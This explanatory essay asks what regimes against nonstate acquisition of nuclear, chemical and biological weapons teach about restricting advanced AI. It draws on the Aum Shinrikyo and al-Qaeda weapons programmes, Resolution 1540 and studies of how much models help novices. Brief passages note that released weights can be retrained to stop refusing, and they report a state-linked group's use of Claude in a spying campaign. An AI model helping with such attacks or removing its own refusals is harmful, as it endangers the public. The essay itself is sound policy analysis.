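# What Regimes Against Nonstate Weapons Acquisition Teach About Restricting Advanced AI

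## What capability denial is and why it is proposed for AI

Capability denial means keeping an actor from getting the materials, equipment, knowledge or services it needs to do harm. Deterrence instead threatens those who use them, and defence tries to limit the damage from attacks that do occur. Since the 1970s governments have built a large system to deny access to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, at first mainly to other states and, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, increasingly to terrorists and smugglers. The idea has now reached AI policy. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from nonstate actors.

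The standard definition of a nonstate actor, from UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004), is an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The definition does not depend on motive, so it covers a broker who sells centrifuge parts without his government's knowledge as well as a terrorist cell.

### Three routes to a weapon

William Tobey, a former US nonproliferation official, writes that terrorists or rogue states that want a nuclear weapon must make, steal or buy fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium at the weapon's core. The same three routes apply to any weapon, if "buy" also covers gifts from a friendly government.

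Making a nuclear weapon from scratch is close to impossible for anyone but a state. *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), a report by the US National Academies, found that the biggest barrier is getting enough fissile material, and that expertise matters less. In 1977, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that a small group could possibly design a crude device if somebody gave it the material. Such a device would be unreliable, with a low and unpredictable yield, but in a major city it could still kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Since no known terrorist group can run an enrichment plant, a group that wanted to build a weapon would in practice have to steal or buy the material first.

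Chemical weapons are easier to make than nuclear weapons. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly to mine uranium, hire Russian nuclear scientists and buy Russian nuclear technology, but failed each time (National Academies, *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks*, 2024). The cult then made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

A thief who steals a finished nuclear weapon has to get past its use controls, devices that block unauthorised detonation. All US weapons have them, but the National Academies committee noted that little is publicly known about how well other countries' controls work. It added that thieves who could not detonate the weapon might still extract its fissile material, and it would not rule out help from insiders.

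The committee thought it highly unlikely that a terrorist group would get a weapon from a nuclear state's arsenal. Governments have a particular reason not to hand one over, because investigators could analyse the debris, or a captured weapon, and narrow down where it came from. Private sellers have been the more practical problem. In February 2004 the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a sales network for nuclear programmes. He was a nonstate actor selling to states, and the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* counts the episode among the events that prompted the resolution.

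The committee knew of no terrorist group that had acquired a nuclear weapon, an improvised nuclear device or a "dirty bomb" (which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion) in the fifteen years before its report. This is encouraging but weak evidence that denial works, because few groups have tried hard and the physics is difficult even where export laws aren't enforced.

### The layers of the weapons regimes

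Treaties are the oldest layer of these regimes. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and states that have them promise not to transfer them to anyone. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban whole classes of weapon. Each treaty binds only the states that join it, and the Stimson Center describes the result as a patchwork of different memberships and provisions.

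The Security Council tried to cover the gaps with Resolution 1540, which it adopted in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every member state. The Council required all states to give no support to nonstate actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit those actors from acquiring such weapons.

Exporters need a licence to ship goods on a control list. The Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear exporters, published the first international nuclear list in 1974. Many later lists also cover dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and weapons uses.

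Control lists achieve little if one country refuses a sale and another makes it, so exporting states formed supplier groups to agree on common lists and guidelines. The Nuclear Suppliers Group first met in 1975, after India tested a nuclear device. The Australia Group began doing the same for chemical goods in 1985 and later added biological ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) distinguishes formal treaties from informal arrangements. Supplier groups are informal because members coordinate but each government decides its own licences.

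Physical protection means guards, vaults, accounting and staff vetting. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, originally set rules for material in international transport. A 2005 amendment extended them to material in domestic use and storage.

Interdiction, which means stopping suspect shipments in transit, is the last resort. The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative for this purpose in 2003 as a voluntary programme that states joined by invitation.

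Physical protection is meant to prevent theft, and control lists, supplier groups and interdiction are meant to block supply. These layers of control reach someone who makes a weapon himself only indirectly, through criminal law and through the ingredients and equipment he has to get from others.

### Weights, compute and what an AI regime could restrict

A current AI model consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, a developer repeatedly has the model predict what comes next in huge amounts of text and other data, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. The finished weights fit on ordinary storage devices.

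Training takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, which developers count in arithmetic operations. The clusters that train the most advanced models may contain hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Running a finished model means passing a user's input through the weights to produce an answer, and running a single copy takes only a tiny fraction of that hardware. Copying the weights costs next to nothing. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model unobserved and can also train it further, for instance so that it stops refusing requests.

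A regime of denial for AI could therefore restrict three different things.

Only the developer and the parties it trusts have unreleased weights, which resemble a guarded stockpile. Denying others access to them means preventing theft, including by employees, and controlling deliberate transfers.

An open-weight model is one whose weights are published for anyone to download. No one can recall the copies afterwards, so denial has to come before publication. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) concluded from the downloadable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek that once a capable model runs on a user's own hardware, no provider can detect misuse, enforce safety guardrails or verify what the model is for.

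Hosted access means using a model that stays on the provider's computers. The user sends a request through an app or a programming interface and gets only the output back. The provider can check who the customer is, keep records, refuse a request and close an account. A supplier can do none of this with a centrifuge it has already shipped, so hosted access is more like a continuing service than an export of goods.

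A nonstate actor could acquire an AI model by the same three routes as a weapon. It could train one, steal unreleased weights, or get one from a supplier by downloading it or opening an account. The law tries to close the supply route for weapons, but for AI that route is normal and lawful. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a contribution to a US-Chinese expert dialogue, Kyle Chan points out that a few hundred dollars buys the use of a frontier model, one at the leading edge of current capability.

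### The case for borrowing from the weapons regimes

The fullest argument for denial in AI comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper relies on the threat of sabotage by rival states to deter any state from making a bid for AI dominance. For terrorists and other "rogue actors", it proposes nonproliferation, modeled on the regimes against weapons of mass destruction.

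Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, reconstructs the argument for such proposals in her 2025 reply, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. AI is becoming much better at programming and scientific research, and at some point those skills could make it far easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. There are enough malicious people that some will try. Society cannot reliably stop them today, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. Therefore only a strict nonproliferation regime will do. Toner accepts every step except the conclusion.

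The programme of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang has three parts:

- Compute security: governments track where advanced AI chips are and keep them from rogue actors, in part through features in the chips' own firmware. The authors' parallel is the control of fissile material.
- Information security: developers and governments lock down the weights of models that could do great harm, along with sensitive research.
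- AI security: developers build in technical safeguards that make a model less likely to help with an attack.

These parts do not cover the three objects of control evenly. Information security protects unreleased weights. AI security applies mainly to hosted access, where the user cannot tamper with the safeguards. The programme can do much less about published weights. Compute security might still limit who can run a very large model at scale, but it can do little to restrict one that fits on a few chips.

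The proposal has a political advantage over most arms control because rivals can want the same thing. Chan argues that the United States and China share an interest in preventing AI-enabled attacks by nonstate actors, and that common safety guidelines would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which a malicious user seeks out the least restrictive model in either country. Supplier groups exist to stop buyers from exploiting similar differences between countries' rules.

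### Why others doubt it

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get without them, and in their view AI has no input comparable to enriched uranium. They add that AI is a general-purpose technology, so controls on it affect a great deal of ordinary business, and that its strategic value increases gradually, whereas a state either has the bomb or does not. This last difference matters for competition between states but much less for terrorism, where the worry is that a model will cross the threshold of being able to take a novice through making a pathogen.

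Toner bases her objection on that threshold. She separates frontier targets, such as the most advanced system at any moment, from fixed-capability targets, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. The cost of reaching the frontier keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any given capability falls steeply once somebody has achieved it. Often within a couple of years, a task that needed a world-class cluster can run on a gaming chip. She compares this to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with enough land becomes a suspect because of the traces in the soil. Controls in that world would become more invasive and less effective every year.

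If a capability initially costs C to produce, the cost falls by a factor of k each year, and a malicious group can spend B, the group can afford the capability after log(C/B) / log(k) years. With invented figures of $100 million for C, $100,000 for B and 10 for k, that takes three years. If the initial cost were ten times higher, it would take only one year more.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nonproliferation would also burden people other than its targets. They estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most, so real enforcement would have to cover open-weight models and even hosted access, through licences that give governments continuing power over what companies and researchers may release. They cite the US government's attempt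 to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan also call nonproliferation brittle, because one technical advance that makes training cheaper could defeat it.

Most of these critics want society to prepare for the capabilities to spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Examples include patching software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. These measures work whichever model an attacker used, and even if the attacker used none.

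Still, the critics do not show that denial is useless. Toner favours limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability because delay lengthens what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability. She concedes that the buffer may prove too short if AI advances very fast. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires legislation, funding and coordination, which the US federal government has handled poorly. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether denial should last indefinitely or only until other measures are in place. A few months may be enough to fix the worst holes in widely used software but not to build vaccine factories, so the case for a longer delay against biological threats is stronger than the critics tend to allow.

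### Denying a rival state and denying a nonstate actor

Most export controls on AI so far have targeted states, above all China. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to Chinese buyers in order to slow China's military and technological progress. Such a policy can succeed despite some smuggling, because the United States still gains something if China gets some of the chips it wants but not enough for the largest clusters.

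A policy against terrorists can tolerate fewer leaks, since one group with one sufficiently capable model may be enough to defeat it. Such a group would also need far fewer chips. Toner considers chip controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many players can assemble the huge clusters that train frontier models. Evidence that chip controls have slowed China is therefore of little use in predicting whether they would stop a cult.

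Nonstate actors are much weaker than states. They seldom have an intelligence service that could steal model weights or the money to train a frontier model, so they depend on what others publish, sell or fail to guard. They also cannot sign treaties or admit inspectors, so denial has to work through the states and companies around them. Rivals are unlikely to cooperate on controls aimed at one another, but they may cooperate on denying capabilities to nonstate actors. The US-China dialogue on AI agreed in September 2026 does not go that far. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) observes that it has no enforcement or verification mechanisms.

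The two targets overlap in practice. Khan was a private seller to governments, and a government could pass stolen weights to a group it sponsors. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the same dialogue as Chan, notes that models, cloud services and skilled people constantly move between state and nonstate actors, and that private companies often fall between the two categories. A rule against nonstate actors that ignores states will miss some of the most likely thieves and suppliers.

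## Choosing what to deny

A government can guard only a few things well, so before it writes rules it has to find the step that an adversary can neither skip nor replace. For a nuclear weapon, that step is getting fissile material. For chemical and biological weapons, the step has to be inferred from the attempts of the handful of groups that tried to make them.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best documented of these groups. *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the Japanese edition of a Center for a New American Security study, reconstructs its programmes from interviews and correspondence with former leaders, several of them on death row.

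Money was no obstacle for the cult, which spent about $7 million on a hopeless election campaign in 1990. The United Nations later put the cost of the cult's chemical plant at $30 million. About 100 members built and ran the plant. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, according to *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, a shorter account by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the same project, but roughly a dozen leaders kept the key weapons work to themselves.

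The biological programme began in 1990 and never succeeded. The cult tried botulinum toxin first and anthrax later. It sprayed tonnes of liquid in and around Tokyo but, as far as anyone knows, made no one ill. Its members did not order bacteria from a culture collection, because they feared that police could trace the order after an attack. They tried to steal an anthrax strain from a laboratory and failed. A sympathiser then apparently supplied a harmless vaccine strain. Bleek thinks the programme most likely failed because the cult never had a dangerous strain of either organism.

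The chemical programme went much faster. It started in earnest in mid-1993, and within a couple of months one trained chemist, working largely from published literature, had made a first small amount of sarin. The cult bought chemicals and equipment through its own companies, and Danzig and colleagues found that it had little trouble getting what it wanted. When Australian officials confiscated chemicals from the cult's luggage in September 1993, it bought more in Australia. But the $30 million plant never produced any sarin, so every sarin attack relied on laboratory batches. The plant's managers tried to scale up a laboratory process without anyone who had run such a project, and the cult failed to recruit an experienced Russian engineer.

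Police did more damage to the cult's weapons programmes than suppliers did, even though the policing was very lax. In October 1990 officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled a weapons site that the police didn't know about. After its sarin attack in Matsumoto in June 1994, which killed eight people, the police suspected a local resident. On 1 January 1995 the press reported traces of sarin by-products near the cult's compound, and the leaders destroyed their finished sarin. Japan had no law against making poison gas, so the police planned a raid over a kidnapping instead. The cult heard of the plan and hurriedly made a weak batch for the Tokyo subway attack, which killed 13. Danzig and colleagues believe that the purer sarin the cult had destroyed would have been deadlier.

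### Al-Qaeda and Islamic State

Al-Qaeda started later and spent far less. In a memo of April 1999, which a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, its deputy leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. (Aum's leader drew the opposite lesson from his own failures. He decided, Bleek reports, that American warnings were a trick to make terrorists waste their time.)

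Al-Qaeda's biological weapons program had a start-up budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri recruited Rauf Ahmad, a Pakistani government microbiologist, who looked for equipment and cultures at scientific conferences in Europe. Equipment and literature were openly for sale, but Ahmad reported that he had not found a disease-causing strain of anthrax. In 2001 Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with an American degree in biology, spent several months trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar airport, according to the US commission on the September 11 attacks. The American-led invasion ended the work that autumn. Nobody has produced evidence that al-Qaeda ever had a dangerous strain.

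Unlike the other two, Islamic State held territory with a university, factories and an income from taxes and oil. It gained laboratories and industrial chemicals when it took Mosul in June 2014, and its ranks already included people from Saddam Hussein's old weapons programme. No reliable public figure exists for what it spent on chemical weapons or how many people worked on them.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons ban, confirmed that sulfur mustard was used in the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015. A joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations attributed that attack to Islamic State in 2016, and in 2017 it also attributed a September 2016 attack at Umm Hawsh to the group. In 2024 the OPCW's own investigators added a second attack on Marea, on 1 September 2015. The group had first used a confirmed chemical weapon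 about fourteen months after capturing Mosul. Export licences could do little to prevent this, since so much of what the group needed was already inside its territory. An air strike killed one of its leading chemical specialists in January 2015, American forces captured another in 2016, and in 2017 the group lost Mosul, its main base for chemical weapons work. The confirmed chemical attacks killed far fewer people than the group's bombs did.

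### Why these weapons are rare

*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that in the years after Aum's attacks, prominent American officials and scholars predicted that terrorists would use such weapons to cause mass casualties within five or ten years. No attack on that scale followed, and supporters of denial attribute this partly to denial. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note that there has been no nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years and think the nuclear regimes probably contributed.

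If denial were the main reason groups failed, they should have failed when they tried to get a controlled item and couldn't. The chemical programmes do not fit this pattern, because Aum bought its ingredients and Islamic State captured them. That does not make chemical controls useless, because Aum made most of its purchases in Japan, where export rules did not apply, and before the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. But Aum's case does show that a group with one good chemist can make chemical weapons if it can buy the ingredients freely.

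The biological programmes fit better. Aum and al-Qaeda both seem to have failed at the same step, obtaining a dangerous strain. Aum never tried to buy one from a culture collection because it feared leaving a record, so the paperwork deterred the cult without any official having to refuse a request.

Even here, a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down, competes strongly with denial as an explanation for Aum's failure. Danzig told reporters that a biologist needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", while a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to GSN's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). His study compares biological production to a sport or a foreign language. The man in charge of Aum's bacteria had trained on viruses. Bleek considers the failure overdetermined, which would mean that no single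 barrier was decisive. Even with a dangerous strain, the cult would have struggled to grow it, would almost certainly have exposed its own members, and would have spread it badly.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, sent them. If that is right, one person with lawful access to the strain and decades of practice did what a rich cult could not. Because Ivins had both the strain and the skill, the case doesn't show how much each contributed, but it suggests that someone with both needs neither millions of dollars nor an organisation.

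Organisation can even be a handicap. Because Aum was secretive, it chose its scientists from trusted believers, whatever their training. It also valued rank over competence. The chemist who knew most about sarin had little standing, and he told his interviewers that his superiors made him use a worse method than his own. Danzig and colleagues expect other terrorist groups to have similar trouble, because they all have to hide. Islamic State had much less need to hide while it held Mosul, and it produced a usable weapon.

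Lack of interest probably explains most of the silence from everyone else. As a rule of thumb, Danzig and colleagues estimate that a conventional bomb takes days to make, a chemical weapon weeks, a biological weapon months and a nuclear weapon years. A group that wants results soon will choose a conventional bomb. But some groups must have lost interest because the materials were hard to get, and nobody can count them.

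Police and military action has the clearest record. Arrests and the fear of raids twice made Aum destroy its own work, an invasion ended al-Qaeda's project, and Islamic State's programme declined as the group lost territory. Denial helped mainly by forcing groups onto slower, clumsier routes, which gave police and armies more time to act, although the Japanese police used that time poorly.

These cases are too few to give a precise estimate of how often such programmes succeed. If n independent programmes have all failed, the highest chance of success per programme compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That is 78% for the two biological programmes, and it would still be 26% after ten straight failures. The sample is also skewed because it contains only discovered programmes, and there is no comparison group that operated without controls. The cases can disprove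 sweeping claims, such as that ordinary groups can brew germs in a kitchen or that nobody outside a government can make nerve agent, but they cannot show how much of the rarity is due to denial.

### Uranium, chemicals, germs and weights

The cases do show why denial is easier for some items than for others. The table compares three weapons ingredients with model weights.

| | Fissile material | Chemical precursors | Dangerous pathogens | Model weights |
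|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce? | Yes. Only large, costly plants make it | Mostly not. Industry uses many of them in bulk | Partly. Few laboratories hold them, but some occur in nature | Only until someone publishes or leaks them |
| Copyable? | No | No, but often replaceable | Yes, by growing them | Yes, perfectly and at almost no cost |
| Detectable? | Fairly well, through radiation and strict accounting | Poorly in trade, better from residues | Poorly | Hardly at all once outside the developer's network |
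| Recoverable? | Yes | Yes, until someone uses them | Only if nobody kept a sample | No |
| Skill needed afterwards | High, but perhaps within reach of a small expert group | A trained chemist | High and hands-on | Low to run a model. The rest depends on the harm |

Fissile material is close to an ideal target for denial, and chemical precursors are a poor one because so many people buy them for legitimate uses. Model weights most resemble pathogens, because anyone who has a copy of the weights or a sample of the pathogen can make more, and a thief may leave the original in place. Unlike a file of weights, though, a culture can weaken or die in storage, and its owner has to know how to keep it alive.

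Of the five properties, copying matters most to the design of a regime. If inspectors stop nine out of ten uranium smugglers, buyers get only about a tenth of the uranium, but a single successful theft of a model can supply everybody. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of holders and p is each holder's yearly risk. With an invented risk of 2% each, the chance of a leak is about 10% for five holders and 64% for fifty. For anything that can be copied, the number of holders therefore matters as much as how well each one is secured.

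### What released weights bypass

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues compared computing power with enriched uranium. Advanced chips are physical goods that come from very few suppliers, so governments can count them and keep them from particular buyers, which is much harder with algorithms or data. However, Sastry and colleagues thought the comparison did not hold for model weights. Although information about nuclear weapon design has often spread, it was rarely enough to build a bomb, because the recipient still had to get uranium or plutonium. Weights are as easy to copy as a design, but someone with moderate machine-learning skills who downloads them avoids the expense of training and needs only enough compute to run the model.

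*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a recent example, Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Compressed to half a byte per weight, as is common, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes and would just fit on eight high-end chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A home computer couldn't hold it, but a group with a fraction of Aum's budget could buy a machine that can, and a poorer group could rent one by the hour.

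The argument shows less about harm than about access, though. A person who wants to release a pathogen and downloads a model still has no pathogen and no laboratory experience. For that person, the weights are much like a bomb design in that they are useful, possibly very useful, but not the last thing needed. The material for a cyberattack, by contrast, is software, which the model itself can write and run, so getting the weights may bypass the only hard step.

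*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker 2024) argues that attention should go to training data rather than to compute and weights. It calls training compute a bad guide to what a model can do, because developers have matched large models using far less of it. It also calls the debate over publishing weights futile, since attackers can extract training data and imitate a model just by querying it. The point about compute is sound and gets stronger as training becomes cheaper. The point about weights goes too far, because imitating a large model takes a great many queries, which a provider can notice and cut off, and the imitator still has to pay for training. Most of the data in a general model is public text that nobody can restrict. Withholding data makes more sense for small specialised collections, such as laboratory results on how changes to a virus affect its behaviour.

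### How much AI helps a novice

Withholding a model achieves something only if the model adds to what people can already find online. Researchers call this added help "uplift" and often express it as a ratio, the success rate of people with AI divided by that of people with only the internet. A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference.

Early trials found that access to a language model had little effect. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a randomised exercise from 2024 in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, and access made no significant difference (p = 0.64). Results from exercises done on paper had changed by 2025, when, according to the same table, Anthropic's models scored 2.53 (Claude Opus 4) and 1.70 (the smaller Sonnet 4).

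The largest effect comes from work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that experts had taken. The models often did better alone than with a novice. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, the leading model got 43.8% right, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering within their own fields (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026).

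Laboratory work gave a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the biggest public trial of this kind. They put 153 people with little laboratory experience in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and set them five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models of the time, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. Neither group got a protocol or a lesson in technique.

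Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The gap was larger in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, though the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A later pooled analysis estimated about a 1.4-fold uplift on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

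The trial is weak evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, though many readers took it as strong support. Only nine participants finished, so the data for the main outcome are consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. More importantly, a lack of tacit knowledge may not be what stopped the participants. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong materials. Models from 2026 answered more accurately. The participants might have done better with good instructions, but nobody has yet published a trial of similar size with the newer models.

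Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They and their co-authors at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills. This is expert judgement, not an experiment, and Aum's record counts against it to some extent. But Aum had no adviser that could look at a photograph of a failed culture and suggest what went wrong. Developers now test AI models for that sort of judgement. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks on raw experimental data, the kind of work that involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes another evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out simulated laboratory work on its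 own. If laboratory robots could reliably do the physical work, a novice's lack of manual skill would matter less.

The newest human trial adds little evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small exercise in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus, some using a pre-release version of the company's Beam model and others using Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But the company says the study is not statistically significant, and one participant's result was an outlier, so the trial can't establish that there is no effect.

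There is no equivalent of Hong and colleagues' trial for cyberattacks, and the best evidence measures what models do by themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in March 2026 that the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company network to completing more than half of it in eighteen months. Each attempt cost about £65. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude for an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The operators were not novices, and they had to check Claude's output because it contained made-up results. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

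None of these results strictly measures novice uplift. But a model that completes most of a cyberattack on its own leaves a beginner much less to get wrong, and no laboratory work follows. The case for denying powerful models to nonstate actors is therefore strongest for cyberattacks. In biology, the case is stronger for people with some training than for complete beginners because, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests, trained people can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

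### Which AI inputs are true bottlenecks

An input is a bottleneck if a nonstate actor needs it, cannot make it or find a substitute, and can get it only from someone who can refuse to supply it.

Algorithms fail this test because researchers publish many of them and carry the rest from job to job. Most training data fail it too. The compute for running a model also fails, because a few rented chips are enough and an order for them looks like any other small customer's.

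Large-scale training compute is practical to deny. The clusters are hard to hide, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. No known terrorist group could assemble such a cluster secretly. But denying compute stops only groups that want to train their own frontier model, and hardly any would bother if they could download or rent one.

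Unreleased weights also pass, as long as few people hold them and nobody publishes anything comparable. The case is weaker for small specialised models. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test the institute built to see whether coding agents can recreate biological AI tools from limited public information. The institute expects agents to get better at this. Where agents succeed, withholding a tool's weights protects very little, and it may be better to guard its training data.

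No one can refuse access to a model once its weights are published, so hosted access is a bottleneck only for abilities that no downloadable model can match. Open-weight models still trail closed ones at cyberattacks, so a provider's refusal can matter a good deal there.

Getting a pathogen, or the materials to build one, remains a bottleneck for biological weapons outside AI, so a regime that guards both well can tolerate some leakage of models. Cyberattacks have no comparable bottleneck. The only AI inputs worth strictly denying to cyberattackers are unreleased frontier model weights, hosted access to the same models, and clusters large enough to train equally capable ones.

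## Binding every state through Resolution 1540

In early 2004 the weapons treaties left large gaps. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige its members to punish a private citizen who builds or brokers a bomb, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The chemical and biological weapons treaties do require members to apply their bans to people on their territory, but many members had not passed the necessary laws, and non-members did not have to. A. Q. Khan's suppliers had exploited such gaps.

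A new treaty would have taken years to negotiate, and states could again have stayed out. In September 2003 US President George W. Bush therefore asked the Security Council to require all UN members to criminalise proliferation, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials. The Council had set a precedent seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it ordered every state, in Resolution 1373, to make financing terrorism a crime.

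The five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) can each veto a resolution. They negotiated a draft among themselves for months before showing it to the ten elected members. China had them remove a reference to interdiction. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004, seven months after Bush's speech.

### What the resolution requires

The main duties are in the first three operative paragraphs, the numbered ones that follow the preamble.

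Paragraph 1 bars governments from giving "any form of support" to nonstate actors that try to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. It does not restrict a state's own arsenal or the help it gives other governments. This omission made the resolution acceptable to countries with nuclear weapons, including those outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

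Paragraph 2 requires each state to pass and enforce laws that prohibit nonstate actors from doing any of those things. The laws must also cover attempts, complicity, assistance and financing. The paragraph's phrase "in particular for terrorist purposes" does not make a terrorist motive a condition.

Paragraph 3 deals with the ingredients. States must:

- account for sensitive items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport
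- protect them physically
- police their borders against smuggling and illegal brokering
- control exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, along with the financing and transport of such trade, check end users, and punish violations.

For a dangerous pathogen, locks should make a vial hard to steal, and an inventory should show if one is missing. If someone steals a vial anyway, customs officers may find it at the border. Export licensing should stop a company from selling the same strain to a suspicious buyer abroad.

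The Council called these ingredients "related materials", defined as materials, equipment and technology that could be used for the weapons and are either on a national control list or covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements". "Arrangements" seems to refer to supplier groups, which would give their lists some influence over countries that never joined. But the Council did not name the groups, and it only called on states to develop control lists "when necessary". The resolution therefore requires every state to control exports without specifying exactly which goods.

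The standard states must meet is just as loose. Laws and controls must be "appropriate" and "effective", and the Council defined neither word. A law that nobody enforces is plainly not effective. "Appropriate" presumably allows a country without a nuclear industry to use much simpler accounting than France. The vagueness helped to win a unanimous vote and lets very different legal systems comply in their own ways. It also makes it hard to prove a state in breach unless it has done almost nothing. The 1540 Committee, which the Council set up to follow implementation, records the measures states have adopted but has no power to set a minimum standard.

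### Binding force and renewals

Chapter VII of the UN Charter allows the Council to issue orders once it has found a threat to the peace. All members agree in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives that duty priority over their other treaties. The Council signals an order with the verb "decides", which opens all three of the paragraphs above. "Calls upon", which it used for control lists and outreach to industry, generally signals a request.

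Resolution 1540 is binding but carries no automatic penalties. During the debate in 2004, several governments worried that the United States might later cite it to justify force, as it had cited earlier resolutions on Iraq. Britain's ambassador assured them that the resolution authorised no enforcement action and that any such action would need a new decision.

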